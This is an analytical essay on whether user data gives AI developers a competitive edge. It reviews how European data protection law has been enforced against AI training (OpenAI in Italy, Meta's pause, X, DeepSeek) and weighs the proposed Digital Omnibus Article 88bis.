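*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms whose products improve as customers use them. It distinguishes two ways this can happen. In across-user learning, data from some customers improves the product for everyone, so the firm with the most customers has the better product and attracts still more. In within-user learning, the product improves for each person as it learns their habits, which makes switching to a rival less attractive.

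How much user data protects a leading developer from rivals depends on how quickly the gains from more data level off. Suppose an assistant handles 80% of requests correctly after learning from a million chats, 88% after 10 million and 89% after 100 million. A rival with 10 million chats would nearly match a leader with 100 million. If accuracy at 100 million chats were 96% instead, the leader would be well ahead and could use that lead to collect even more chats.

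AI developers can use data from their users to improve their models. Chats show what people ask for, and a user who keeps rephrasing the same question has probably not had a good answer. Developers can use ratings, or choices between two answers, to train a second model that predicts what people like, then use it to score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Logs from AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software, record every step the agent took and sometimes whether the user kept the result. Developers can also turn common failures into practice tasks for the model.

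In 2023, Vipra and Korinek judged these effects "relatively minor" compared with the cost advantages of large scale. The OECD is more worried. Its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) lists feedback loops from user data among the factors that could give a few developers a lasting lead. So far, the loops have not been strong enough to do that. Although OpenAI had far more users than its rivals in 2024, Korinek and Vipra found that the leading models were close substitutes. The OECD also found that developers stayed among those offering the best models for their price for only a few months at a time.

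Exclusive data may matter more for start-ups. *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 2,517 AI start-ups, of which 325 replied. Among those that answered the question about training data, 56% used some data that they had collected themselves and could keep from others. In a comparison of about 150 firms, those with their own data raised significantly more venture capital between January 2019 and May 2020, after allowing for factors such as age, location and earlier funding.

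Taken literally, the estimate implies about 15 times as much. A gap that large probably reflects the difference between start-ups that raised money in those 17 months and start-ups that raised none. Investors may also prefer capable founders, who are better at getting data. These firms were building specialised products before large language models were widely available. A start-up today can adapt an existing model and may need much less data, although Vipra and Korinek point out that doing so for a specialised task still takes data from that field. The firms that have this data are often the developer's customers, such as hospitals and manufacturers.

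### Model developers now have user data too

OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer short of first-party data. By late 2025, their terms and Google's allowed them to train on consumers' chats. OpenAI does so unless the user opts out, a choice it introduced in April 2023. Anthropic had previously used consumer chats for training only in limited cases, such as when someone sent feedback. In August 2025 it announced that it would ask users of its free and paid consumer plans for permission, with the switch set to "on" by default. If users agreed, it would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Google uses chats with its Gemini app unless people turn off a setting that saves their activity, and in September 2025 it extended this to samples of the files they upload.

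All three companies exclude most business customers' data from training by default. This limits how much they can learn from some of their most valuable users. A bank's agent logs may contain the kind of long, difficult task a developer wants its model to practise, but the developer needs the bank's agreement to train on the logs.

The change alters who gains from a privacy law. Limits on third-party data used to threaten OpenAI more than Google, but now they could protect OpenAI from newcomers, unless a newcomer can buy chats or a court orders a leader to share them. Canayaz and colleagues looked for this pattern among voice apps. However, there is evidence that the leading developer at the frontier often changes, which suggests that the advantage from user data is still modest.

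### When chats change hands

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, shows one way user data can reach another firm. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license nearly everything it owned, including its users' conversations.

It was unclear whether Character.AI could sell its users' chats. The company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and thought it might permit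 the sale of at least some chats. The office asked for a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect consumers. The court ordered one, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

On 16 November, a new company called Smirks and Pangs signed a contract to buy the platform for $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports three terms that mattered for users:

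- The court had to let the chats and account data move without asking anyone for further consent.
- The court had to free the buyer from liability for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale.
- Character.AI's assurances about privacy consents and age checks would lapse once the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments of its own for afterwards.

A week later, 42 attorneys general objected. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them in minors' names, and many chats discussed subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. The Illinois Attorney General warned that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell the chats.

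Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a higher bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the buyer would keep the service running and needed the chats so that users could still see their histories. It also said no accounts or data of users under 18 would transfer. The court still had to approve the sale, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

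Both descriptions of the sale can be true, because a buyer that keeps the service running can also train other models on the chats, unless the court's order or another law prevents it. Privacy law's limits on trading data are therefore weaker when the data comes with a whole business, as it also does in a merger.

The price gives a rough idea of what the data was worth. The $32 million bid comes to about $1.50 per American account, and it also covered the brand, the apps, the AI models and users in other countries. That is very little for the conversations of people who typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to the Justice Department's filing. But the sale was forced, the data's legal status was uncertain, and conversations with fictional characters are of limited use for training a model to write software. Chats from a general assistant could be worth far more.

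Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that the buyer belongs to a venture fund, Octave Fund I, and that $24.7 million of the bid was in cash. The data therefore didn't go to a leading AI developer. A single case can't show who usually buys such data, but a well-funded entrant could have afforded this price.

### Computing power, money and talent

Other costs at the frontier are far higher. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive but each answer costs little, so the average cost falls as a firm sells more answers. If training costs $1 billion and each answer costs a further 0.1 cents, the average cost is 1.1 cents for a firm that sells 100 billion answers and 0.2 cents for one that sells a trillion. If two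 firms trained equally good models, they would also duplicate the training cost.

Vipra and Korinek named computing power, data and talent as the scarce inputs. They expected developers to run short of good public text, which would make the emails, searches and documents held by large technology companies more valuable and encourage developers to join forces with those companies. But they expected the main barrier to be the growing cost of computing power for larger models. They predicted intense competition behind the frontier, where models need less computing power.

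In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, the same economists, Korinek and Vipra, counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra still saw a risk of greater concentration later, because fixed costs remained high.

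More recent evidence on competition is mixed. The OECD counted 47 language model developers in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and found that quality-adjusted prices had fallen by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best available model at some price rose from two to eight in three years. That count includes cheap models that are the best for their price, so the eight developers' models may not be equally capable. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning a few firms dominate it.

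*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that the AI market will look more like the electricity grid than a monopoly search engine, with many providers and prices close to cost. The comparison fits its argument poorly, because many companies can generate electricity but the grid that carries it is a standard example of a natural monopoly. Falling prices also don't rule out concentration, since firms may be selling cheaply now in the hope of having fewer rivals later.

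User data is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a new frontier developer, given how much money the largest firms invest. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. The supply of computing power is also concentrated. In 2023, three companies had 74% of the global cloud market, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for the chips used to train AI. An entrant without access to those chips could not train a frontier model, even with excellent data. xAI showed that an entrant with enough money could reach the frontier quickly.

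Talent is scarce too, but it moves between companies more easily than data. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and brought their experience of building large models with them. Someone leaving OpenAI today could not bring ChatGPT's conversation logs in the same way. A newcomer can hire a rival's engineers if it pays enough, but it usually has to attract its own users to get data from them.

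User data is therefore more likely to determine which developer wins when all of them can afford the computing power. It should matter most for products such as personal assistants, where knowing the user's habits helps a lot and software cannot easily check whether an answer was good, and least in mathematics and programming, where developers can make their own problems and tests.

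## How has data protection law been applied to AI training, and who bore the cost?

In Europe, both a platform with years of users' posts and a start-up with a web scraper usually rely on legitimate interest as the legal basis for training a model on personal data without asking the people concerned. The platform could ask for consent instead, but would lose the data of everyone who refused. European regulators had no common position on whether legitimate interest was enough until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, and several had already taken action by then.

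### What a developer has to show

Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, supervises most of the large American technology companies in Europe because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In September 2024 it asked the EDPB for a common position, and the EDPB responded with Opinion 28/2024. The EDPB accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interest, but only if they pass all three steps of the test and can document that they did.

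Most developers can pass the first step, because building a chatbot or a system that detects fraud counts as a legitimate interest.

A developer fails the second step, necessity, if a model trained without personal data would work just as well. The amount of personal data also matters. A company building a coding assistant might justify training on public code, but would struggle to explain why it kept the programmers' email addresses.

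In the third step, the balancing test, regulators look at how sensitive the data is, what harm could follow and whether people could reasonably have expected this use. Someone who posts publicly under their own name has more reason to expect it than someone whose details were posted by a stranger. Mentioning the use in a privacy policy is not enough on its own. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could justify processing users' data on the scale that Meta did.

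A developer that would otherwise fail this step can add safeguards beyond those the law already requires. The EDPB's examples include:

- waiting between collecting the data and training on it, so that people have time to object
- letting anyone opt out without giving a reason
- replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones

- telling people about the training through emails or media campaigns.

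Some of these measures are much easier for a platform. Meta can notify every account holder and put an objection form in its app, while a start-up that scraped a forum may have no way to reach the forum's members. Both face the same test, but a firm with its own users has more ways to pass it. The test may soon become easier for everyone. According to *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, EU governments backed an amendment in October 2026 that would presume a legitimate interest for AI.

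### If the training was unlawful

A regulator that finds a breach can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to delete some of the data. If that is not enough, it can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model. Any such order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether it is technically and financially feasible. A large developer could use another model while it retrained, but a start-up with only one model might have to close.

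The EDPB also considers what happens when a company uses a model after unlawful training:

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer runs the model itself, and the model still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case, and the earlier breach can count against the developer in the balancing test |
| Another company runs the model, and it still contains personal data | That company must have made an appropriate check that the developer trained the model lawfully |
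| The developer has made the model anonymous | The earlier breach does not affect the use of the model, because the GDPR no longer applies to it |

The second situation affects the many start-ups that build products on someone else's model. They must consider where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has ruled against the developer. Few can investigate this themselves, so they may choose a well-known supplier, as websites did in 2018.

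The third situation gives developers a reason to make their models anonymous, but the standard is high. The chance of anyone extracting personal data from the model must be insignificant, whether they attack it deliberately or just ask it questions. The developer has to support its claim of anonymity with evidence, such as tests of how well the model resists attacks, which adds to the fixed costs of compliance.

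### Italy's case against OpenAI

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no office in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A company with a main office there normally deals with one lead regulator, in the country where that office is, under an arrangement called the one-stop shop. Because OpenAI had no such office, any national regulator there could take action against it.

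Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted first. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and added age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ChatGPT then returned to Italy.

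In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found, among other breaches, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The court ruled for OpenAI on jurisdiction and did not decide whether the training was lawful. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that jurisdiction was the first of OpenAI's ten arguments. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and the Irish regulator had become its lead authority in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to the Irish regulator, as other national regulators had done with theirs. The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when the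 ruling came out.

OpenAI therefore paid no fine, but it still lost several weeks of business in Italy and had to pay for three years of legal work. To suspend the fine during its appeal, it also had to provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million. A start-up with €2 million in the bank probably could not have obtained such a guarantee.

In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American firm that makes the companion chatbot Replika. The fine was €5 million, over Luka's legal basis for using data and its lack of age checks. That is a third of OpenAI's fine, though Luka has a tiny fraction of OpenAI's resources.

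### Meta's pause

In May 2024, Meta told its European users that it would train its Llama models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, going back to 2007. Users could object, but Meta would not ask for consent. On 6 June, noyb complained to 11 national regulators (Arnal, 2025, *AI at Risk in the EU*). Meta paused the plan eight days later at the Irish regulator's request.

Britain kept a broadly similar version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so it offers a useful comparison. Meta paused its plans there too, but after talks with the British regulator it announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead. The regulator praised Meta for making it easier to object, but did not formally approve the training. In the EU, the Irish regulator waited for the EDPB's opinion, and Meta did not start training until May 2025. The pause lasted three months in Britain and more than 11 in the EU.

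Arnal concludes that the way Europe organises enforcement causes more trouble than the law itself. The comparison supports this, though it is only one case. The longer EU process caused delay, but it also led Meta to improve its notices and objection forms, remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum thinks the final plan bore little resemblance to the original. However, Meta kept its main legal choice, which was to rely on legitimate interest and let people opt out.

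A German consumer organisation sought an injunction to stop Meta's AI training. On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The court reached this view in urgent proceedings after only a summary review, so it did not settle the question permanently.

The delay kept Meta from training on its European posts for almost a year, but it could keep training on other data and had ample income from advertising. Although regulators also made Meta improve its safeguards, they left its advantage in first-party data largely intact, because it kept its exclusive archive. A newcomer has no comparable collection of posts, and even if it managed to scrape Facebook's, it could not notify Facebook's users.

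### X, Google and private messages

The Irish regulator took a harder line with X, Elon Musk's social network, which had begun using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop the training. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended that September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time a lead regulator had used such urgent powers against AI training.

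The Data Protection Commission went on to open a formal inquiry in 2025 into X's use of European data to train generative AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) relays a POLITICO report about Grok Bot, an AI agent that gathers information for its users. POLITICO reported that X had trained models on information the agent had collected about other people. X confirmed in November 2026 that it had suspended this practice.

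In September 2024, the Irish regulator also opened an inquiry into whether Google had properly assessed the privacy risks before training its PaLM 2 model. Google has since replaced PaLM 2 with several generations of Gemini, so a decision against the company might have little effect on its current products.

The regulator's most recent intervention could matter more. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several global technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private emails and direct messages, which AI agents can read once a user connects an account. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because the other people in a conversation probably do not know that an agent is reading it.

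This limits incumbents of both kinds. A company that runs an email service cannot use its agent to turn customers' messages into training data. The same rule limits newcomers. Users can connect a newcomer's agent to their Google or Microsoft email accounts, which could get the newcomer around the platforms' control of data, but the newcomer cannot train on what the agent reads. The rule therefore denies the platforms a potential advantage while also removing one of the few ways a newcomer could catch up.

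### Informal supervision and unpaid fines

Most of the Irish regulator's work on AI takes place before any formal case. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary system in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launch. The system covered about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies named in the report include Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and the regulator assessed thousands of pages of their documents. Most of the discussions ended with recommendations.

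These discussions are a burden, but they can also help a company learn what the regulator will accept before it spends money on a launch. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, counts 498 supervision engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025. The companies started 43% of them (about 214), which suggests that they saw some benefit.

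Small firms have had less individual help. During 2025, the regulator met trade associations, co-hosted webinars and opened a public consultation on small businesses' difficulties with the GDPR, which it plans to use to write guidance for them. A regulator with 295 staff cannot discuss every start-up's product in detail, and it makes sense to concentrate on the products that affect the most people. As a side effect, the largest companies get the most tailored advice.

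Large companies can also delay paying fines. By September 2026, the Irish regulator had imposed fines of about €4.5 billion, but companies had paid barely €20 million, or 0.4%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and appeals can take years. Most of these fines had nothing to do with AI. Companies may still have to pay them, but they can keep using the money in the meantime.

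Appeals can also succeed, which helps only firms that can afford them. In the same month as the OpenAI ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

### DeepSeek and uneven enforcement

European regulators responded differently to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap chatbot became popular in January 2025. Italy's Garante banned the chatbot within days, while the French and Spanish regulators opened investigations. In June 2025, Berlin's regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal because DeepSeek was sending users' data to China. The Italian ban was still in force in March 2026.

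DeepSeek is one of the few newcomers to have challenged the American developers, so excluding it from a market protects them from a competitor. The protection is limited because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so an Italian company can run one on its own servers without sending data to China.

Arnal uses the cases of DeepSeek and Meta to argue that uneven enforcement hurts start-ups most. Each EU country has its own data protection authority, Germany has a further 16 at state level, and three more countries apply the GDPR from outside the EU. That makes 46 potentially different interpretations. Arnal cites a 2024 European Commission report in which businesses complained that some national authorities do not follow the EDPB's guidelines. The report also describes a disagreement between authorities in three countries about the right legal basis for clinical trials. Large technology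 companies can pay lawyers to handle these differences and fight regulators in court, while start-ups probably cannot.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek is a typical start-up, and Arnal does not measure what start-ups spend. Arnal cites an open letter from business leaders in support, but the signatories include the heads of Ericsson, Pirelli, Spotify and Thyssenkrupp, all large companies.

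The one-stop shop also weakens the argument. A French start-up normally has the French regulator as its lead authority, even if it has customers in every EU country. DeepSeek, and OpenAI in 2023, faced many regulators at once because they had no office in the EU. A European start-up still has some reason to worry about other regulators, because they can object to its lead regulator's decisions. Its business customers may also have to satisfy their own national regulators, so a hospital in Bavaria might reject a product that one in Paris would buy.

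Statements by the leaders of two European model developers suggest that the GDPR was not their companies' main complaint, though they don't show that it is cheap to comply with. The founder of Aleph Alpha, a German developer, said in 2024 that having a European language model was no longer enough to sustain a business or justify the investment. In 2025, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, joined other business leaders in calling for a two-year pause in applying parts of the AI Act, a separate law.

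### Products withheld from Europe

Developers have also launched some AI products late in the EU or kept them out altogether:

| Product | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Opened in the United States and Britain in March 2023, and in the EU in July | The Irish regulator said Google had not given it enough information about privacy |
| Meta's assistant, Meta AI | Meta put off the European launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | Meta said the assistant would be second-rate without training on European posts |
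| Meta's Llama models that can process images | Meta withheld them from the EU in 2024 | Meta called European regulation unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached American iPhones in October 2024, and those in the EU in spring 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |

Only the first two delays clearly resulted from data protection law. Companies that want politicians to relax regulation also have a reason to blame it for delays. Meta launched its assistant in Europe two months before it began training on European posts, so it evidently did not need those posts to offer the product.

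A delay can hurt other companies more than it hurts the developer. Google and Meta lost a few months of European use of products that earned them little at the time. A European start-up that wanted to build on Llama's image models had to find an alternative, while its American competitors could use them immediately. Arnal makes a similar point about Meta's pause. But a European developer of a competing model might have gained customers while Meta was absent.

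### Who could afford to wait

Apart from Luka, the companies in these cases were large or quickly became so, and all of them were foreign. But this doesn't mean that large companies bear most of the law's cost. A start-up that spends €500,000 a month would spend €5.5 million during an 11-month delay like Meta's before it could train its model. Many start-ups would run out of money first, whereas Meta could pay for the delay with profits from other products.

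Cases against large companies can also help small ones. Meta's dispute led to the EDPB's opinion, which any developer can consult for free. A start-up that began training in 2025 knew much more about what regulators expected than OpenAI did in 2022. It still had to interpret the opinion for its own data, because the EDPB left most decisions for national regulators to make case by case.

Enforcement records leave out firms that never came to a regulator's attention. A founder who drops a medical chatbot after talking to a lawyer pays no fine, and neither does a start-up that ignores the rules and escapes notice, though the rules cost the founder a lot and the start-up almost nothing. To count such firms, researchers would have to survey European developers, including those that gave up, and compare their costs with those of Google or OpenAI.

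## Would looser rules help new entrants or the incumbents?

Meta waited almost a year to train on its European users' posts because regulators had not agreed whether it could do so without consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle that question in the GDPR. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's rules on data protection, cookies, AI and cybersecurity. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission presented the package as a way to save €5 billion by 2029. The part that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the data part is still under negotiation.

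### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

The Commission's proposed Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. A developer would still have to show that it needed the personal data and that people's rights did not outweigh its interest. It would also have to minimise the data, be open about its use and give people an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

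The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, at first rejected the idea. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes a draft of 15 April 2026 in which governments explicitly opposed the article. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that similar wording was back in the draft five weeks later. By September, Ireland, which chaired the negotiations, had turned it into a new Article 88bis, and on 21 October the governments adopted that version as their negotiating position.

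Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out what the Council agreed. It differs from the Commission's proposal mainly in the safeguards:

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI | Legitimate interest, with a balancing test | The same |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing GDPR right, which a firm can refuse if it has compelling grounds |
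| Other safeguards | Specific duties on data minimisation and transparency | A reference to the GDPR's general duties |
| Sensitive data, such as health records | Allowed in AI systems where removal is not feasible | Allowed only as an incidental leftover, which the firm must delete or, if it can't, keep out of the model's output and away from third parties |
| Pseudonymised data, with names replaced by codes | Not personal data for a firm that cannot identify the people | Definition of personal data unchanged, but a separate article has much the same effect for third parties |

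In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), Europe's teaching unions (ETUCE) complained that the September draft had dropped the right to object, along with an exclusion for children. Governments put a right to object back in early October, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though not all of them did so because they thought it went too far. Germany wanted looser rules for small firms. Estonia, Latvia and Bulgaria had objected to writing a rule for one technology into a law that otherwise treats all technologies alike.

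The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the three institutions negotiate a final text. Its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, said at a consumer group's event that there could be no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, a conservative who ran Meta's EU lobbying before entering Parliament, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Their colleagues have proposed more than 1,500 amendments. A draft report from June would have strengthened privacy protections and reversed some of the relief for business, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, which puts the draft closer to Kaljurand's position.

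### How much would the article change?

The privacy group noyb thinks the Council's article would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI". It reads the article as assuming that a company's interest overrides the rights of the people whose data it uses, even if they have never been its customers. The group dismisses the safeguards the Council added, arguing that firms would have to follow them even if the article did not mention them.

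Cornelißen, by contrast, reads Article 88bis as keeping the balancing test, because it refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes the test. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, and European regulators accepted in 2024 that they could. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an analysis of the Commission's version, concludes for the same reason that the practical benefit would be limited. The outcome would still depend on what data a firm used, why, and at what risk to the people concerned.

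Cornelißen's reading follows the wording more closely, but noyb's fear still has some basis. ETUCE argues that once the law names AI as a legitimate interest, courts and regulators may presume that AI is valuable and start the balancing already leaning in its favour. noyb itself made this milder argument in an earlier statement, *KI* (2026), predicting that the balance would favour AI in almost every case.

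Private messages would be a good test of the two readings. The Irish regulator considers it unlawful to train on emails that an AI agent reads. It could maintain that position under Cornelißen's reading, but would need much stronger grounds for it if noyb is right.

The same uncertainty weakens the case for the reform. If regulators must still balance the interests in every case, developers gain little certainty. They gain a lot only if that balancing becomes a formality, and then the Council has given up much more privacy than it admits. A middle possibility is that the article only stops national courts from ruling out legitimate interest for AI in principle, which would give some help to a start-up that can't afford to fight such a case.

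Article 88bis also concerns only the legal basis, and purpose limitation is a separate requirement. Unless the final law lifts that requirement for AI, noyb's phrase "virtually no restrictions" overstates what a platform could do with its archives.

### The argument about competitiveness

Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, said the Council's changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The best evidence for this is that American investors' retreat from European start-ups eased as the GDPR became more familiar. A statute applies in every member state and binds the courts, unlike the regulators' 2024 opinion. One clear rule could therefore save small developers legal fees and reassure their investors.

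The promised savings are modest, however. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so €5 billion comes to less than €170 each, and that figure covers the whole package, not just the AI article. Some of the people who handle compliance also oppose the change. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish finance opposed letting firms use personal data for AI without consent. They may know the costs of compliance better than most, though their jobs also depend on the rules.

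*Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, finds no convincing evidence that protecting people's rights explains Europe's weakness in AI. Europe accounted for 22% of the world's high-tech research spending in 2003, against 55% for the United States, and its share had fallen to 18% by 2013, five years before the GDPR applied. A shortage of money is a more obvious cause, since private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 came to $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and about $50 billion in the EU. Bruegel also points to China, whose developers were an estimated two months behind the Americans despite strict and constantly changing rules.

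The research figures show that Europe's problem is older than the GDPR, but the GDPR may still have made it worse. Europe also had a data protection law from 1995. The venture capital studies suggest that the GDPR reduced investment, but by far too little to explain a gap of $421 billion. China's rules on chatbots mainly restrict what a model may say, and a country can be strict about that while still letting developers collect a great deal of data.

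Bruegel is more persuasive about how large the effect is than about whether it exists. It also accepts that regulation can burden small companies more than large ones and favour market concentration. A reform could therefore change which firms compete within Europe even if it did little for Europe's position against America.

Other critics would like simpler rules but doubt that this package provides them. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, argues that businesses invest where they can understand the rules and predict how regulators will enforce them. By that standard, Berjon finds a few useful provisions in the Commission's proposal and more that would work against its aims. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) makes a similar complaint about the Commission's definition of personal data. If the same record were personal data for one company but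 not another, firms would have to argue about whether the GDPR applied before they could start to comply with it.

Truth on the Market, a blog generally sceptical of regulation, has similar doubts from the opposite political direction. Its *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (June 2026) argued that changing the text would disappoint unless the EU also changed how authorities enforce it, and that the Council was instead moving decisions into guidance from the regulators' own board. Meta's much shorter delay in Britain, under nearly the same law, supports the argument about enforcement.

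### A platform and an entrant

None of this settles who would gain within the industry. Suppose a platform and an entrant both want to train a model in Europe. The open web contains 800 billion tokens of useful text, but legal doubts lead both firms to use only 600 billion. The platform also holds 400 billion tokens from its own users and feels safe using 100 billion of them. The entrant has no users yet. The law could then change in three ways:

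- (a) Scraping the open web becomes clearly lawful, so both firms use all 800 billion tokens.
- (b) Firms may freely reuse data from their own users, so the platform uses all 400 billion tokens it holds.
- (c) Small firms have less paperwork.

| | Platform's training text | Entrant's training text | Platform's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 700 billion | 600 billion | 17% |
| (a) Lawful scraping | 900 billion | 800 billion | 13% |
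| (b) Free reuse of own data | 1,000 billion | 600 billion | 67% |
| (a) and (b) together | 1,200 billion | 800 billion | 50% |
| (c) Less paperwork | 700 billion | 600 billion | 17% |

Lawful scraping helps both firms, but it helps the entrant relatively more because the entrant has no other source of data. Letting firms freely reuse their own users' data helps only the platform. Article 88bis does not distinguish between scraped data and data from a firm's own users, so it would have both effects to some degree. In this example, the entrant ends up with a third more text than before but still falls further behind the platform.

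The example makes the entrant's position look better than it would be, because a platform can scrape the open web while using logins and technical barriers to keep others from scraping its own pages. Making scraping lawful under the GDPR would not require Facebook to give others access.

It may also overstate how much the platform's gain matters. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, a model the size of Chinchilla trained on the platform's data would have a loss about 0.4% lower than the entrant's at the start, and about 1% lower after both changes. User data that the web cannot replace matters more, and it is often also the most private, so the balancing test matters most for that data.

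The strongest part of noyb's case is its argument that the change mainly benefits companies that have collected Europeans' data for decades, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. It says most European companies have neither comparable data nor the capital to compete. Even Salla, who wants the rules relaxed, seems to share some of this worry. She would prefer European companies to use European data themselves, but has suggested bringing it into trade talks with the United States so that American companies would at least have to pay for it.

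The group also warns that American providers could train their models on data that European companies store with them. This is less certain, because a cloud company that processes data for a customer must follow the customer's instructions, and the Council's text would not change that by itself. The danger is greater when a small customer, such as a school, accepts a large supplier's standard terms without negotiating.

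Of the three changes, only less paperwork helps small firms without also helping large ones. In the earlier cost example, compliance turned the start-up's profit of €160,000 into a loss of €50,000. Halving its fixed compliance costs would save it €100,000 and leave it with a profit of €50,000. The platform would not qualify, so it would save nothing.

Germany has pressed hardest for relief of this kind. In comments to the Council of the EU (2026), it asked to exempt small and medium-sized firms and low-risk processing from the GDPR as far as EU law allows. Stroebele Romero reports that observers considered the plan unrealistic and that some of Germany's allies did not support it. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the Council agreed only that the Commission should report on whether the burden on small and medium-sized firms is proportionate. The Council's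 other savings are open to firms of any size. For example, firms would have to tell regulators about a data breach only if it posed a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so.

An exemption would also help AI developers less than hairdressers. A start-up that trains a model on millions of people's data is hardly a low-risk processor, and if it succeeds, it soon stops being small. Its business customers would still be subject to the GDPR, so they would probably ask for much the same documents.

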